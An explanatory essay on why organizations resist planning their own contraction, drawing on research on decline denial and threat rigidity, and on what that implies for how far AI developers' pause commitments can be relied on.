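# Why organizations resist planning their own contraction, and what that means for AI pause commitments

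## What it means for an AI developer to commit to pausing

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop or delay training or releasing AI models under stated conditions. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models available, or ones close to them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and others followed. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies had set conditions for halting a release, and eight had set conditions for halting development. Anthropic was among the eight, but it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

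Research suggests that organizations seldom plan their own contraction, meaning any deliberate reduction in what they do, and that their leaders often deny the need for it. If the same holds for AI developers, a promise to pause may be weakest when it falls due. Judging this requires knowing what a developer does day to day, which of those activities it could stop, and how much a typical promise leaves unspecified.

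### How a developer makes and releases a model

To build a model, a developer's staff and contractors first collect and filter data such as text and images. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then makes the raw model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

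Evaluators use some of the tests to check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or automate AI research. They may run these tests during training, before release and afterwards. Test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

A company can deploy a finished model internally, to its own people only, or externally, to customers, who usually reach it through an app or through a connection that lets their own software call the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These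 reviews are natural places for a pause, since the company has to make a decision there anyway.

The stages overlap in practice, though. A developer may be pretraining one model, testing another and selling a third in the same week. So pausing a developer means choosing which of these activities to stop.

### What a developer could stop

A training run is technically easy to halt. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a halted run where it stopped. But they lose time, because halting delays the model's testing, release and income. Meanwhile, the chips sit idle or are used for other work.

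How much a pause achieves depends on which kinds of training it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, capabilities have improved increasingly through post-training and extra computation at the time of use, rather than through larger models alone. A company could therefore keep a promise not to pretrain new models and still release markedly better ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, focuses on post-training and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

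Internal use is less visible than public release, and stopping it may hurt the company more than outsiders expect. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that frontier developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research. Withdrawing such a model from staff would slow that research, presumably including safety research, and delay later models, though customers would notice nothing at first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of how the European Union's AI law treats internally used models, adds that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. A promise that covers only public release does not restrict a model that the company keeps for itself.

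Holding back a release disrupts a company's expected income and the plans of waiting customers. Nearly everything else continues. The company still sells its older products, it can keep training its next model, and its employees may keep using the model it held back.

Computing capacity is different because every other activity depends on it. A developer could cancel chip orders, close data centers or let leases lapse, and a large enough cut would slow training, research and service to customers at the same time. But contracts make it hard to save money this way. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had multibillion-dollar commitments to cloud providers but customers who could leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.) *Anthropic Files Its S-1*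 (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. A developer with obligations like these could stop training immediately and still owe much of the money for the chips.

Withdrawing a model already in use affects people outside the company. One firm's customer service chatbot may run on another firm's model, and would need a new model if that one were withdrawn. In the version of its policy that METR examined, Anthropic said it would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not reduce the risk by other means.

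That works only while the developer controls the weights. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers can hardly trace such models once versions spread, and cannot go back and revise the choices they made in training. So for an open-weight model, the last chance to contract is before release.

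### Contraction, decline and the length of a stop

An organization contracts when its leaders decide to do less. This is easy to confuse with organizational decline, which is a substantial loss of resources such as money, customers or staff over time, whether or not the organization chose to shrink.

Contraction and decline can occur separately. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was profitable and had $131 billion on hand in October 2026; the next month it announced a delay to its next pretraining run, which was a small contraction without decline. Kahn worries that customers could leave Anthropic while its cloud contracts stayed in force, in which case the company would be losing resources without having reduced its activity. Much of the research on how organizations shrink concerns organizations in decline, but a pause commitment may require a company to contract while it is growing fast.

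Stops also differ in length, and a delay has an expected end. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the company's delay at "at least six weeks". A company can plan around a delay like that because staff keep their projects and the chips have a planned next use.

A pause of unknown length ends when a condition is met, and nobody can say when that will be. Microsoft, for instance, promised in its framework to pause development and deployment until safeguards catch up with the risk. That might take a month, but because some safeguards do not exist yet, it might also take longer than any company can keep its researchers waiting. Anthropic (2026), explaining its change of policy, cited a report by the research organization RAND that calls its strictest security standard for model weights "currently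 not possible". A developer that had promised to wait for that standard would not know when it could resume.

In a permanent withdrawal, the company retires the product or deletes the weights with no plan to resume. It must then decide what to do with the people and contracts that supported the product or model.

Everyday usage often doesn't distinguish a delay from a pause. StanislavKrym wrote in a headline that pretraining was "paused", but Amodei (2026) wrote of a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent because he was delaying one company's training run by some weeks, while the pause he rejected was a halt to AI development as a whole.

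### Four questions to ask of any commitment

Suppose that an invented developer, Corvane, publishes this pledge:

> If our testing shows that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, we will pause its training and release until we have adequate safeguards. We will update this policy as our understanding improves.

It sounds firm. How much it binds the company depends on the answers to four questions:

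1. What is the trigger?
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What must then happen?
4. Who can change the rule?

The trigger is the event or finding that is supposed to start the pause. Corvane's is a test result showing "substantial" help to a novice. Other companies have used numbers. xAI, for example, said it would deploy its system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. A number like that is easy to check, but benchmark performance may or may not track the danger. Corvane's wording describes the danger more directly, but it is much harder to agree on whether a result counts as "substantial" help.

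Anthropic described this difficulty with its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution. Two honest people at Corvane could look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether the trigger had occurred.

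So it matters who decides. Corvane's pledge refers to "our testing" and names nobody, which in practice leaves the decision to management. In the OpenAI framework that METR examined, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. All of these are conditional commitments, in which the company promises to do Y if X happens and judges for itself whether X has happened. The alternative is an externally triggered mechanism, in which contraction begins when an outside party or an automatic rule requires it.

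Once the trigger occurs, Corvane must stop training and releasing one model. The pledge still allows employees to use that model, and it allows the company to keep selling its existing models and to train a different one of similar strength. The pause lasts until the safeguards are "adequate", so its length is unknown, and Corvane will decide when it ends. A pledge's verb can matter as much as its scope. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, wrote that if it cannot reach a required level of security, it "must" pause further development of the model's capabilities. xAI wrote that in some emergencies it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

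The last sentence of Corvane's pledge lets the company change the rule alone and at any time. It could raise the threshold a month before a test result that would have triggered a pause, without breaking the pledge. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep this power, since the science of testing is young, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Some policies are harder to change than others. Magic, which builds coding models, required its board to approve any higher threshold, with input from outside security and safety advisers.

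Two kinds of wording make it easier for a company to avoid pausing without amending its commitment. An escape clause lets the company set the commitment aside, typically when rivals do not follow similar rules. A competitor-contingent commitment applies only when rivals meet a stated standard or are far enough behind. Corvane's pledge has neither, but it is already loose enough that the company has little need for them.

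The same questions apply to much looser promises. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders would have great trouble detecting.

### The argument in numbered form

The case against relying on promises like Corvane's runs as follows.

1. Organizations rarely plan their own contraction.
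2. The causes of this also operate in AI developers.
3. A pause is a contraction of the relevant kind.
4. Those causes can act on any promise that the organization itself judges and can amend.

Therefore, such a promise is not credible alone.

A further premise points to an alternative:

5. Those causes act less strongly on external triggers.

Premise 1 is the generalization that organizations of many sorts seldom plan their own contraction, which a pause commitment requires. Organizations often cut costs, assets, staff or activities, which management researchers call retrenchment, but usually in response to a decline that has already begun. Two of the proposed causes are decline denial and threat rigidity. Decline denial is the failure of leaders to notice, accept or admit evidence that the organization must contract. Threat rigidity is the tendency under threat to take in less information,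 centralize control and fall back on familiar responses.

Premise 2 applies this to companies in a very different position, which are gaining money and customers quickly. It can be true only if at least some of the causes operate even when a company isn't losing resources.

Premise 3 depends on the distinctions drawn above. A contraction is "of the relevant kind" if it provokes the same resistance that researchers have found elsewhere. Someone could accept that an open-ended halt to all frontier training meets this condition but deny that a six-week delay to one run does, so the premise has to specify the kind of pause.

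Premise 4 covers two ways managers can avoid a pause. If they do not want to find that the trigger has been met, they can interpret ambiguous evidence as falling short of it, or they can accept the evidence and rewrite the rule. A company may prevent only one of these, for example by having an outside laboratory run the tests while keeping the right to change the threshold.

In the conclusion, a "credible" commitment is one that others can expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. The argument doesn't assume that the company is insincere or that it will break its promise. A developer might well pause when the time came, even if outsiders had no good reason to count on it beforehand. The conclusion includes the word "alone" because laws, contracts or public pressure could make the promise credible.

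Premise 5 requires only that an outside authority have less reason to ignore a trigger than the company whose work would stop. An outside authority can decline to act too, even when the trigger has plainly occurred, which is known as forbearance.

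## Why organizations deny decline

The idea that organizations rarely plan their own contraction comes mostly from research on firms, schools and public agencies that were already losing money, customers or pupils. Many of their leaders did not act on evidence of these losses, and some did not seem to believe it.

Leaders who seem to deny decline may lack information about it, disbelieve the information they have, or believe it and keep silent. These situations look alike from outside the organization.

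*Organizational Decline* (Whetten, 1979), a review of the research up to then, gives examples of disbelief and silence. In a study of school districts with falling enrollments, several superintendents refused to accept that the figures were valid. Some were new to the job, but others apparently could not take in such threatening news. Whetten also describes "creative accounting" in failing businesses. Some managers hid bad figures to avoid alarming stockholders and bankers. Others sincerely thought the company was doing much better than the figures showed, and adjusted the accounts to match. Outsiders could not tell from the accounts which managers were hiding the decline and which did not believe in it.

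*A unified framework for incorporating decision-making into explanations of business failure* (Amankwah-Amoah, 2015) cites a finding that around 56% of top executives blame poor decisions on faulty, inaccurate or incomplete data. But executives may find it more comfortable to blame the data than themselves, and the paper also describes leaders whose past successes make them too confident to look for information.

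Leaders may fail to acknowledge decline because they could not have known about it, because they don't believe the evidence, or because they are concealing it. Only disbelief is denial in the everyday sense, and each case needs a different remedy. More testing helps a company that lacks information, but it does little for a company that disbelieves its own tests, where somebody else has to judge the results. A company that knows and says nothing will probably change only if others can find out.

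### Managers trained for growth

Whetten thought the trouble began long before managers saw bad figures. American institutions had grown rapidly since the Second World War, and the people who taught and studied management took growth for granted. Textbooks told students to settle fights over resources by finding a solution in which both sides win. A manager in a growing organization can do this by promising the loser a larger share next year, but in a shrinking organization next year's share will probably be smaller too, so the promise is worth little. Researchers studied problems such as how to coordinate an expanding staff, and few courses dealt with decline.

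A manager who had to shrink something had few precedents to copy. Whetten cites a count of 2.2 million business starts and only 100,000 business deaths in the United States between 1950 and 1975. The second number looks far too low to include every closure, because Starbuck wrote in *Organizations as Action Generators* (1983) that nearly all organizations disappear within a few years. If most closures went uncounted, that would support Whetten's point, since managers can't learn from experiences that nobody recorded.

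Whetten argued that Americans tended to treat success as a personal achievement, which made shrinkage look like personal incompetence. He cited another scholar's view that the chief issue in a declining organization is whether managers are willing to run it, since the capable ones tend to leave first.

Part of this is out of date. Nearly all of the thousand largest American companies cut staff between 1985 and 1990, so managers now have plenty of precedents for layoffs, though precedents for stopping work that is going well are harder to find.

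### Five stages, from blindness to closure

William Weitzel and Ellen Jonsson set out the best-known account of how leaders fail to respond in *Decline in Organizations* (1989). They divided decline into five stages:

1. Blinded. Changes inside or outside the organization have begun to threaten it, but leaders do not see them, often because nobody is watching the right things. Good information would be enough to put matters right.
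2. Inaction. Performance is visibly slipping. Leaders know this, but they expect the trouble to pass or think it too costly to act, so they wait. Prompt action would still work.
3. Faulty action. Leaders now accept that something is wrong and do something about it, but under pressure they choose badly, or choose well and carry it out poorly.
4. Crisis. Everyone can see the danger. Customers, suppliers and good staff are leaving, and only a drastic reorganization can save the organization.
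5. Dissolution. Leaders know that they cannot save it. They can still decide whether to close it quickly or in an orderly way.

Denial occurs mainly in the first two stages. Leaders in the blinded stage lack information or haven't looked for it, while those in the inaction stage have it and explain it away. Concealment isn't specific to any stage, and managers could practice it at any point before the crisis becomes public. A pause commitment is hardest to keep in something like the inaction stage, when leaders have seen a worrying result but waiting another month to pause seems harmless.

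*A Process Perspective on Organizational Failure* (Habersang, Küberling-Jost and colleagues, 2019) classes Weitzel and Jonsson's model as purely conceptual, meaning that they built it from existing ideas and did not test it on cases. Habersang and colleagues re-examined 43 published cases of failure and found four typical paths. Firms on two of the paths, the "laggard" and the "politicized", broadly fit a pattern of inertia. The "imperialist" and the "villain" fit a pattern of radical change, so companies can apparently ruin themselves by doing too much as well as by doing too little.

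Probst and Raisch object to the view that failure is the end of a long decline, because it does not explain why successful companies collapse suddenly. Their examples include AT&T and DaimlerChrysler, two of six former stock market favorites that together lost $510 billion in value between 1998 and 2003. A company that collapses that fast might go from the blinded stage to the crisis stage with hardly any time in between.

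### Why people do not believe in cuts

Leaders are only part of the problem, because everyone else has to believe in the contraction too. In *Organizational Decline and Cutback Management* (1978), the public administration scholar Charles Levine discussed the difficulties of shrinking a public agency. Cutback management means steering an organization toward using fewer resources and doing less.

Levine gave four causes of decline in public agencies. An agency may be too weak politically to defend its budget. It may have deteriorated internally through poor management or outdated routines. The problem that justified its existence may have gone away. Or its surroundings may no longer be able to support it, as when a city loses its taxpayers.

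He then described a choice between resisting decline and smoothing it. An agency head who resists might rally the agency's clients, or trim a popular service slightly so that the public notices and complains. One who smooths might cut the weakest programs first and plan the rest of the reduction in advance. Smoothing sounds more responsible, but it can put the leader's job at risk. Whetten describes a budget cut in New York's state university system, which most campus presidents spread evenly across departments. One president instead ranked programs by past performance and projected enrollment, then cut some severely and expanded others. The uproar soon forced him out.

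In a 1979 follow-up article, Levine called ordinary members' disbelief the "tooth fairy syndrome". Early in a contraction, most people doubt that the cuts are real or permanent and expect somebody to restore the money. This is partly reasonable, because budgets often recover and acting early can hurt a department badly. Levine observed that equal cuts hurt efficient units most, because they have less waste to cut. A department head who economizes in advance may therefore have no painless cuts left to make when the order comes. If enough department heads hold off for this reason, the chief executive hears little from below to suggest that anyone takes the cuts seriously.

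Practitioners expect the same reaction. ICMA, an association of local government managers, advises managers to "overcommunicate" the financial analysis because "people will not want to believe the chief executive" or will resist its implications.

People who work for a cause can also resist cuts by equating them with abandoning the cause. Whetten recounts that New York City officials tried to close a drug rehabilitation center where every client relapsed. Its supporters accused the city of abandoning drug rehabilitation, and the officials felt they had to keep funding the center. Staff at an AI laboratory who believe the world is safer with them at the frontier could defend a training run in much the same way.

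### Facit and the mechanical calculator

Starbuck and several colleagues, among them Paul Nystrom and Bo Hedberg, studied companies in crisis. Their best-known case is Facit, a Swedish firm that made typewriters, office furniture and, above all, mechanical calculators, which its top managers considered its core business. Between 1962 and 1970, employment rose by 70 percent to 14,000, and sales and profits more than doubled. Facit borrowed heavily to build new plants, which, according to Starbuck, let it make better mechanical calculators at lower cost than any other company in the world.

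One of Facit's subsidiaries had designed electronic calculators and computers, but the top managers declined to produce them. Some engineers and lower-level managers understood what electronics was doing to the industry, but their knowledge did not reach the top. The top managers relied on the company's usual ways of gathering information and concluded that its customers would switch slowly because they liked mechanical calculators. Facit had no way of hearing from the people who were buying electronic ones.

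Then demand collapsed. During two years of losses Facit did contract, but its managers closed the typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories. They also came to believe that a company designed to change slowly could not meet the new competition. With bankruptcy close, the board sold Facit to a larger firm. The new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what the company could make, and demand for office furniture at least twice. Salespeople had been turning orders away. Facit recovered in less than a year and added electronic products.

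The case follows Weitzel and Jonsson's stages fairly closely, up to the sale that spared Facit from dissolution. It is a less clear example of denying decline, because Facit was growing fast, not losing resources, when its managers made their worst decisions. They were also willing to close factories, but they protected the activity they thought defined the company. For a frontier developer, that activity would presumably be training new models, which it would have to stop under a pause commitment.

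Starbuck uses the story to support a theory that routines determine what managers notice, and someone with a different theory might have stressed other things, such as the debt. But the quick recovery is hard to dismiss. Demand for typewriters had existed all along, and the old managers were closing the factories that could have met it.

### What growth does to the argument

Researchers had blamed decline for many organizational problems, mostly without checking whether healthy organizations had them too. In *Organizational Dysfunctions of Decline* (1987), Cameron, Whetten and Kim compared more than 300 American colleges and universities whose revenue had grown, held steady or fallen. They asked people who helped run the colleges about the supposed symptoms of decline, such as low morale, conflict, resistance to change and the scapegoating of leaders. Both the declining and the stable colleges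 had these problems, and only the growing ones avoided them.

Cameron's later paper with Smart, *Maintaining Effectiveness Amid Downsizing and Decline in Institutions of Higher Education* (1997), surveyed trustees, administrators and department heads at 334 colleges and measured the loss of money separately from 12 "dysfunctional" attributes.

If stable organizations have the same troubles as declining ones, losing resources can't be the cause, but the absence of growth might be. One reason, suggested by Whetten's remark about textbook conflict management, is that a growing organization can settle conflicts with promises about next year and a stable one can't.

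This evidence makes the research harder to apply to AI developers, which are growing very fast and so should have the fewest of these problems. A critic could fairly say that the literature on decline describes a different kind of organization.

However, the critic can't conclude from this that growing organizations are good at contraction. Cameron, Whetten and Kim asked about conditions inside the colleges as they were, and nobody had asked the growing colleges to stop growing. Under a pause, a developer would have to stop growing, and it might lose the promises that had been preventing internal conflict.

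Whetten had also suggested in 1979 that fast-growing organizations are likely to discount the symptoms of decline because they have had so little experience of it, even though they are used to crises and have elaborate routines for solving problems. Slow growers tend to notice trouble early but lack the spare resources to respond. He also draws on John Argenti's study of corporate collapse, which describes young companies, typically with a charismatic founder, whose managers grow careless with success and dismiss advice to level off. These generalizations from cases are weaker evidence than a survey of hundreds of colleges, but they concern growing organizations. The argument about AI developers has to rest on causes like these, which can operate while money is still coming in.

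### Denial or a reasonable bet?

Managers' decisions are easy to call denial after their company has failed. Facit's managers guessed that their customers would switch to electronic calculators slowly. If they had been right, people might have praised the same decisions as calm.

Suppose a company is losing $10 million a year on a product. It can close the line now at no further cost, or wait two years and lose another $20 million for a chance at a recovery worth $60 million. Waiting pays on average if the chance of recovery is better than one in three. At 40 percent, waiting is worth 0.4 × 60 − 20 = $4 million more than closing. But waiting still fails six times out of ten, and the managers in those cases will look to a later researcher as if they ignored their losses.

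A company may also stay in a shrinking market because of its rivals. In *Bridging Behavioral and Economic Theories of Decline* (1998), Arjen van Witteloostuijn modeled two competing firms, each choosing how much to produce in view of the other's choice, and added a stand-in for organizational inertia. His results support the claim that a firm that purely maximizes profit may endanger its own survival, so apparent stubbornness may sometimes help a company survive.

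So an observer who wants to avoid hindsight bias has to ignore the outcome and ask how the leaders reached their judgment, using only what was on record at the time. Did they say beforehand what result would change their minds? If that result occurred, did they act on it or find a reason to dismiss it? Did they scrutinize bad news more than good news? Did they keep an easy way to reverse course in case they were wrong?

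Facit's managers do badly on these questions. They relied on information about the customers who had stayed, borrowed heavily to expand the product that was at risk, and turned down the alternative their own subsidiary had designed. These criticisms don't depend on knowing the outcome. The superintendents who rejected their enrollment figures are an even clearer case, because pupils are easy to count.

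Danger from an AI model is much harder to measure. With evidence as ambiguous as the results of Anthropic's biology tests, a company might pass all of these checks and still be wrong. A written pause commitment helps in one respect, because it records in advance what should change the company's mind. If the company later rewrites the trigger, outsiders can see the change, though they may not know whether the company learned something or just wanted to avoid pausing.

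### Cases that researchers chose because they failed

The choice of cases weakens the evidence more than hindsight about any single company does. Whetten complained in 1979 that very little of the literature reported empirical research. Most of it consisted of case studies of declining organizations, armchair analysis of those studies, and advice. Forty years later, all 43 cases that Habersang and colleagues re-examined were failures.

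Suppose the leaders of 100 companies dismiss a warning. In 80 of the companies, the warning turns out to be false or the trouble passes, and nobody writes about them. The other 20 fail. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find denial in every one and may conclude that denial leads to ruin, even though most of the companies that dismissed the warning survived.

One reply is to study successes alongside failures. *Five Stages of Decline*, by the business author Jim Collins, presents a popular theory whose third stage is "Denial of Risk and Peril." Collins says his method contrasts companies that became great with others. This is better than looking at failures alone, but a researcher who already knows which company fell may still find denial more readily in that company's past than in its rival's.

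A stronger reply is to choose organizations by their circumstances rather than their outcomes. The study of superintendents did this by looking at districts with falling enrollment, whether or not they later got into serious trouble. Cameron, Whetten and Kim did too, by including colleges that were growing or stable. However, neither study gives a rate of denial. Whetten reports only that "several" superintendents rejected the figures, and the college survey was about other topics.

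The research therefore gives good reason to think that capable leaders can miss or reject clear evidence, even while profits are rising. It gives much weaker support for the claim that organizations rarely plan their own contraction. Establishing that would require counting the organizations that planned to shrink and then did, but a company that shrank on schedule and carried on would hardly appear in this literature.

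## How threat makes organizations rigid

Once the losses began, Facit's managers knew that the company was in danger, but they still protected the calculator factories, so denial can't explain what they did. The theory of threat rigidity is an attempt to explain why people who can see a danger respond by doing more of what they already know how to do.

### From a threat to a habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) set out the theory in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They defined a threat as an event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. They argued that a threat changes two things at once.

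Threat restricts the flow of information in an organization and concentrates control. Threatened people attend to the few cues that seem most important and rely on what they already expected. Messages pile up in overloaded channels, so managers use fewer channels and simpler messages. Decisions also move up the hierarchy, fewer people influence them, and procedures become more formal. Both changes push the organization toward its best-learned response, because little information arrives that might suggest a different one and few people are in a position to propose it.

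A hypothetical furniture maker has survived every slump by cutting prices. Orders fall again, this time because customers have started buying from a different kind of shop. The sales staff know this, but the managing director has canceled the weekly meeting where they would have mentioned it and now approves every decision personally. The director sees only a falling line on a chart, which looks like every earlier slump, and so cuts prices again.

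Staw and his colleagues reviewed existing research on individuals, groups and organizations, and argued that the same pattern appeared at all three levels. For individuals they used psychological studies of stress, largely from the 1940s and 1950s. For groups they used work on cohesion and conformity, and for organizations, studies of crisis and retrenchment. These fields defined "threat" and "control" somewhat differently, and Staw and his colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A person under stress in a laboratory may have less in common with a company losing its main market than calling both situations threats would imply.

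The theory also predicts that a group's response to a threat depends on where its members think the threat comes from and whether they think they can beat it. If they blame an outside enemy and expect to win, they will pull together, support their leaders and press everyone to agree. But if they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion and control should weaken, leaders should become less secure and people should start to dissent.

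This led Staw and his colleagues to question groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's idea that close-knit groups make bad decisions because members value agreement too much. Every case Janis had used involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the closeness of the groups, might have caused the bad decisions. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions in the way Janis predicted.

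They thought rigidity could make an organization more likely to survive or more likely to die, depending on how much conditions had changed. If conditions change only a little, a response that worked before will probably work again, and a threatened organization that stops to reconsider everything may just lose time. A bank that has come through six ordinary recessions by lending less should probably do the same in the seventh. Rigidity makes things worse when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) observe that later writers have mostly linked the idea with bad consequences, which its originators did not intend.

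### Putting more into a failing course

People sometimes confuse threat rigidity with escalation of commitment, putting more resources into a failing course of action, often to justify having chosen it. In the best-known experiment on escalation, also by Staw (*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, 1976), business students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. They learned how an earlier funding choice had turned out, then divided a second sum. They gave the most to the part chosen earlier when they had made that choice themselves and it had gone badly.

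Staw's well-known escalation finding has not replicated reliably. Białek and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants instead invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results.

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Shoreham nuclear plant, which the Long Island Lighting Company expected to build for $75 million. The cost passed $5 billion, and the plant never operated commercially. The company gave it up in a deal with New York State that let it recover much of the money through higher electricity rates. Ross and Staw chose the case because nearly all research on escalation had concerned individuals rather than organizations. It is a single case, though, and researchers were interested in it because it had gone so badly.

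Unlike escalation, which requires an earlier decision that somebody wants to defend, threat rigidity requires only a threat and a habit. A new chief executive with no stake in the old strategy has little reason to escalate but could still fall back on whatever the company does best. Having someone else decide whether to continue should therefore help against escalation, and Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for this when they tested it in a working organization. It would help less against rigidity if the new decision-maker received the same narrow information.

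### Taking more risk when facing a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to contradict threat rigidity. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, such as what they have now. They tend to be cautious with gains but will gamble to escape a loss.

Suppose a manager can either close a product line and lose $60 million for certain, or keep it going with an even chance of losing nothing or $130 million. Keeping it going loses $65 million on average, $5 million more than closing it. Prospect theory predicts that many managers will keep it going anyway, because only that option offers a chance of losing nothing.

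Prospect theory predicts that potential losses make managers more willing to risk something new, whereas threat rigidity predicts that a threat makes them retreat to routine, which is usually less risky. In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) proposed that the two theories concern different kinds of threat. In studies of prospect theory, people had chosen between clear options involving money or lives, while the research behind threat rigidity had examined chaotic situations that nobody could control. A threat to resources should therefore produce risk-taking, and a threat to control should produce rigidity.

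There is some evidence that managers perceive these as separate. In the earlier research that George and colleagues reviewed, managers' ratings of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so they often go together, but a manager could see one without the other. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, separated the two dimensions to test both theories. Threats had the effects that the literature predicted, but opportunities did not. George and colleagues note in a footnote that the reconciliation has a limit, because prospect theory's predictions come to resemble those of threat rigidity when the possible loss and the uncertainty are both extreme.

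### Where the money goes and what the staff do

In his 2005 study *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, Clark Gilbert followed eight newspaper organizations as the internet began to endanger their business. He distinguished resource rigidity, a company's failure to change where it spends its money, from routine rigidity, its failure to change how it works. He found that the same threat could make a company flexible in one of these ways and rigid in the other.

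At the newspapers, managers who had neglected the internet invested substantially in it once they believed it could ruin them. But the same fear made them tighten control and experiment less, and they built websites that largely reproduced the printed paper. Newspapers were less bound by their routines when they ran the online business separately and brought in outsiders, who could treat the internet as an opportunity.

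A large new budget is therefore poor evidence to outsiders that an organization has changed how it works. Eight newspapers in one industry are a small sample from which to draw a general law, but Gilbert followed decisions as they developed, which a survey can't easily do.

In *Decreasing Organizational Size* (1989), Robert Sutton and Thomas D'Aunno distinguished losing money from losing staff, which earlier research on decline had treated as two measures of the same thing. They proposed that losing money makes an organization more "mechanistic", relying more on central control and fixed rules. Losing staff should have the same effect at first, because layoffs frighten people. Later, the rules should relax as the fear fades, since a smaller workforce needs less formal coordination. Sutton and D'Aunno did not test these theoretical proposals in that paper.

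*Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) is a partial check on the idea that threat makes organizations rigid. Amabile and Conti surveyed employees at an American electronics company of more than 30,000 people before, during and after a downsizing meant to cut its workforce by 12 to 15 percent. Employees rated the creativity of their work at 2.73 before the cuts and 2.35 partway through, and their ratings were still below the starting level five months after the cuts officially ended. By then, productivity ratings had recovered and most of the conditions that support creativity had improved modestly.

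The partial recovery fits Sutton and D'Aunno's idea that the fear fades, though Amabile and Conti were not testing that idea. They surveyed a different random sample of current employees each time, so some of the change could reflect who had left.

Asija and Ringov (2025), in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, examined listed American manufacturers between 1991 and 2015. Firms facing a greater threat of losing knowledge became less dynamic in their research and development. The effect was larger where competition was strong and smaller in firms with spare money.

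### How well the theory has held up

The theory is popular but has been tested less than its popularity would suggest. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (*Journal of Management*, 2025), DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed more than four decades of work. They found that researchers who use the theory have often not kept to its assumptions and core arguments, and that the theory itself has developed little. They called for research on which threats produce rigid responses, under what conditions, and how the effects unfold over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Anyone who wants to predict how a particular company will respond to a particular threat needs this information.

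Some experiments contradict the theory. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that stress made leaders and members of small groups more receptive to information from others. A thesis by Laycock reports that people making decisions under threat did worse than others but were more responsive to short-term rewards and less likely to stick with one choice. In another study, threat made people learn faster from feedback but also act more on what they currently believed, which is at least partly what Staw and his colleagues would have expected.

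These studies concern individuals and small groups, where the original evidence was oldest. Amabile and Conti wrote that the theory also had considerable support for whole organizations, but one of the studies they cited was the college survey by Cameron, Whetten and Kim, in which stable colleges resisted change too. Threat can't be the whole explanation unless those colleges also felt threatened.

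The theory is probably best treated as a description of something threatened organizations often do. It can help readers decide what to look for in an AI developer, but they can't use it to estimate the odds that a developer will keep a promise.

### When the habit is training the next model

The research described above concerned newspapers, manufacturers, a power company and volunteers in laboratories, not AI developers. Applying it to them is an inference.

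A frontier developer's best-learned response to a threat is presumably to train another model. Developers have responded to weak products and stronger rivals this way for years, and their staff, chips and budgets are organized around training the next one.

Fast-growing organizations can also become rigid under threat, because threat rigidity depends on people seeing a danger to their vital interests, which they can do even when revenue is rising. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues applied the theory to Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010. The internal stress in these firms was often positive and largely independent of outside events. Threat rigidity could therefore apply to an AI developer more plausibly than most of the research on decline.

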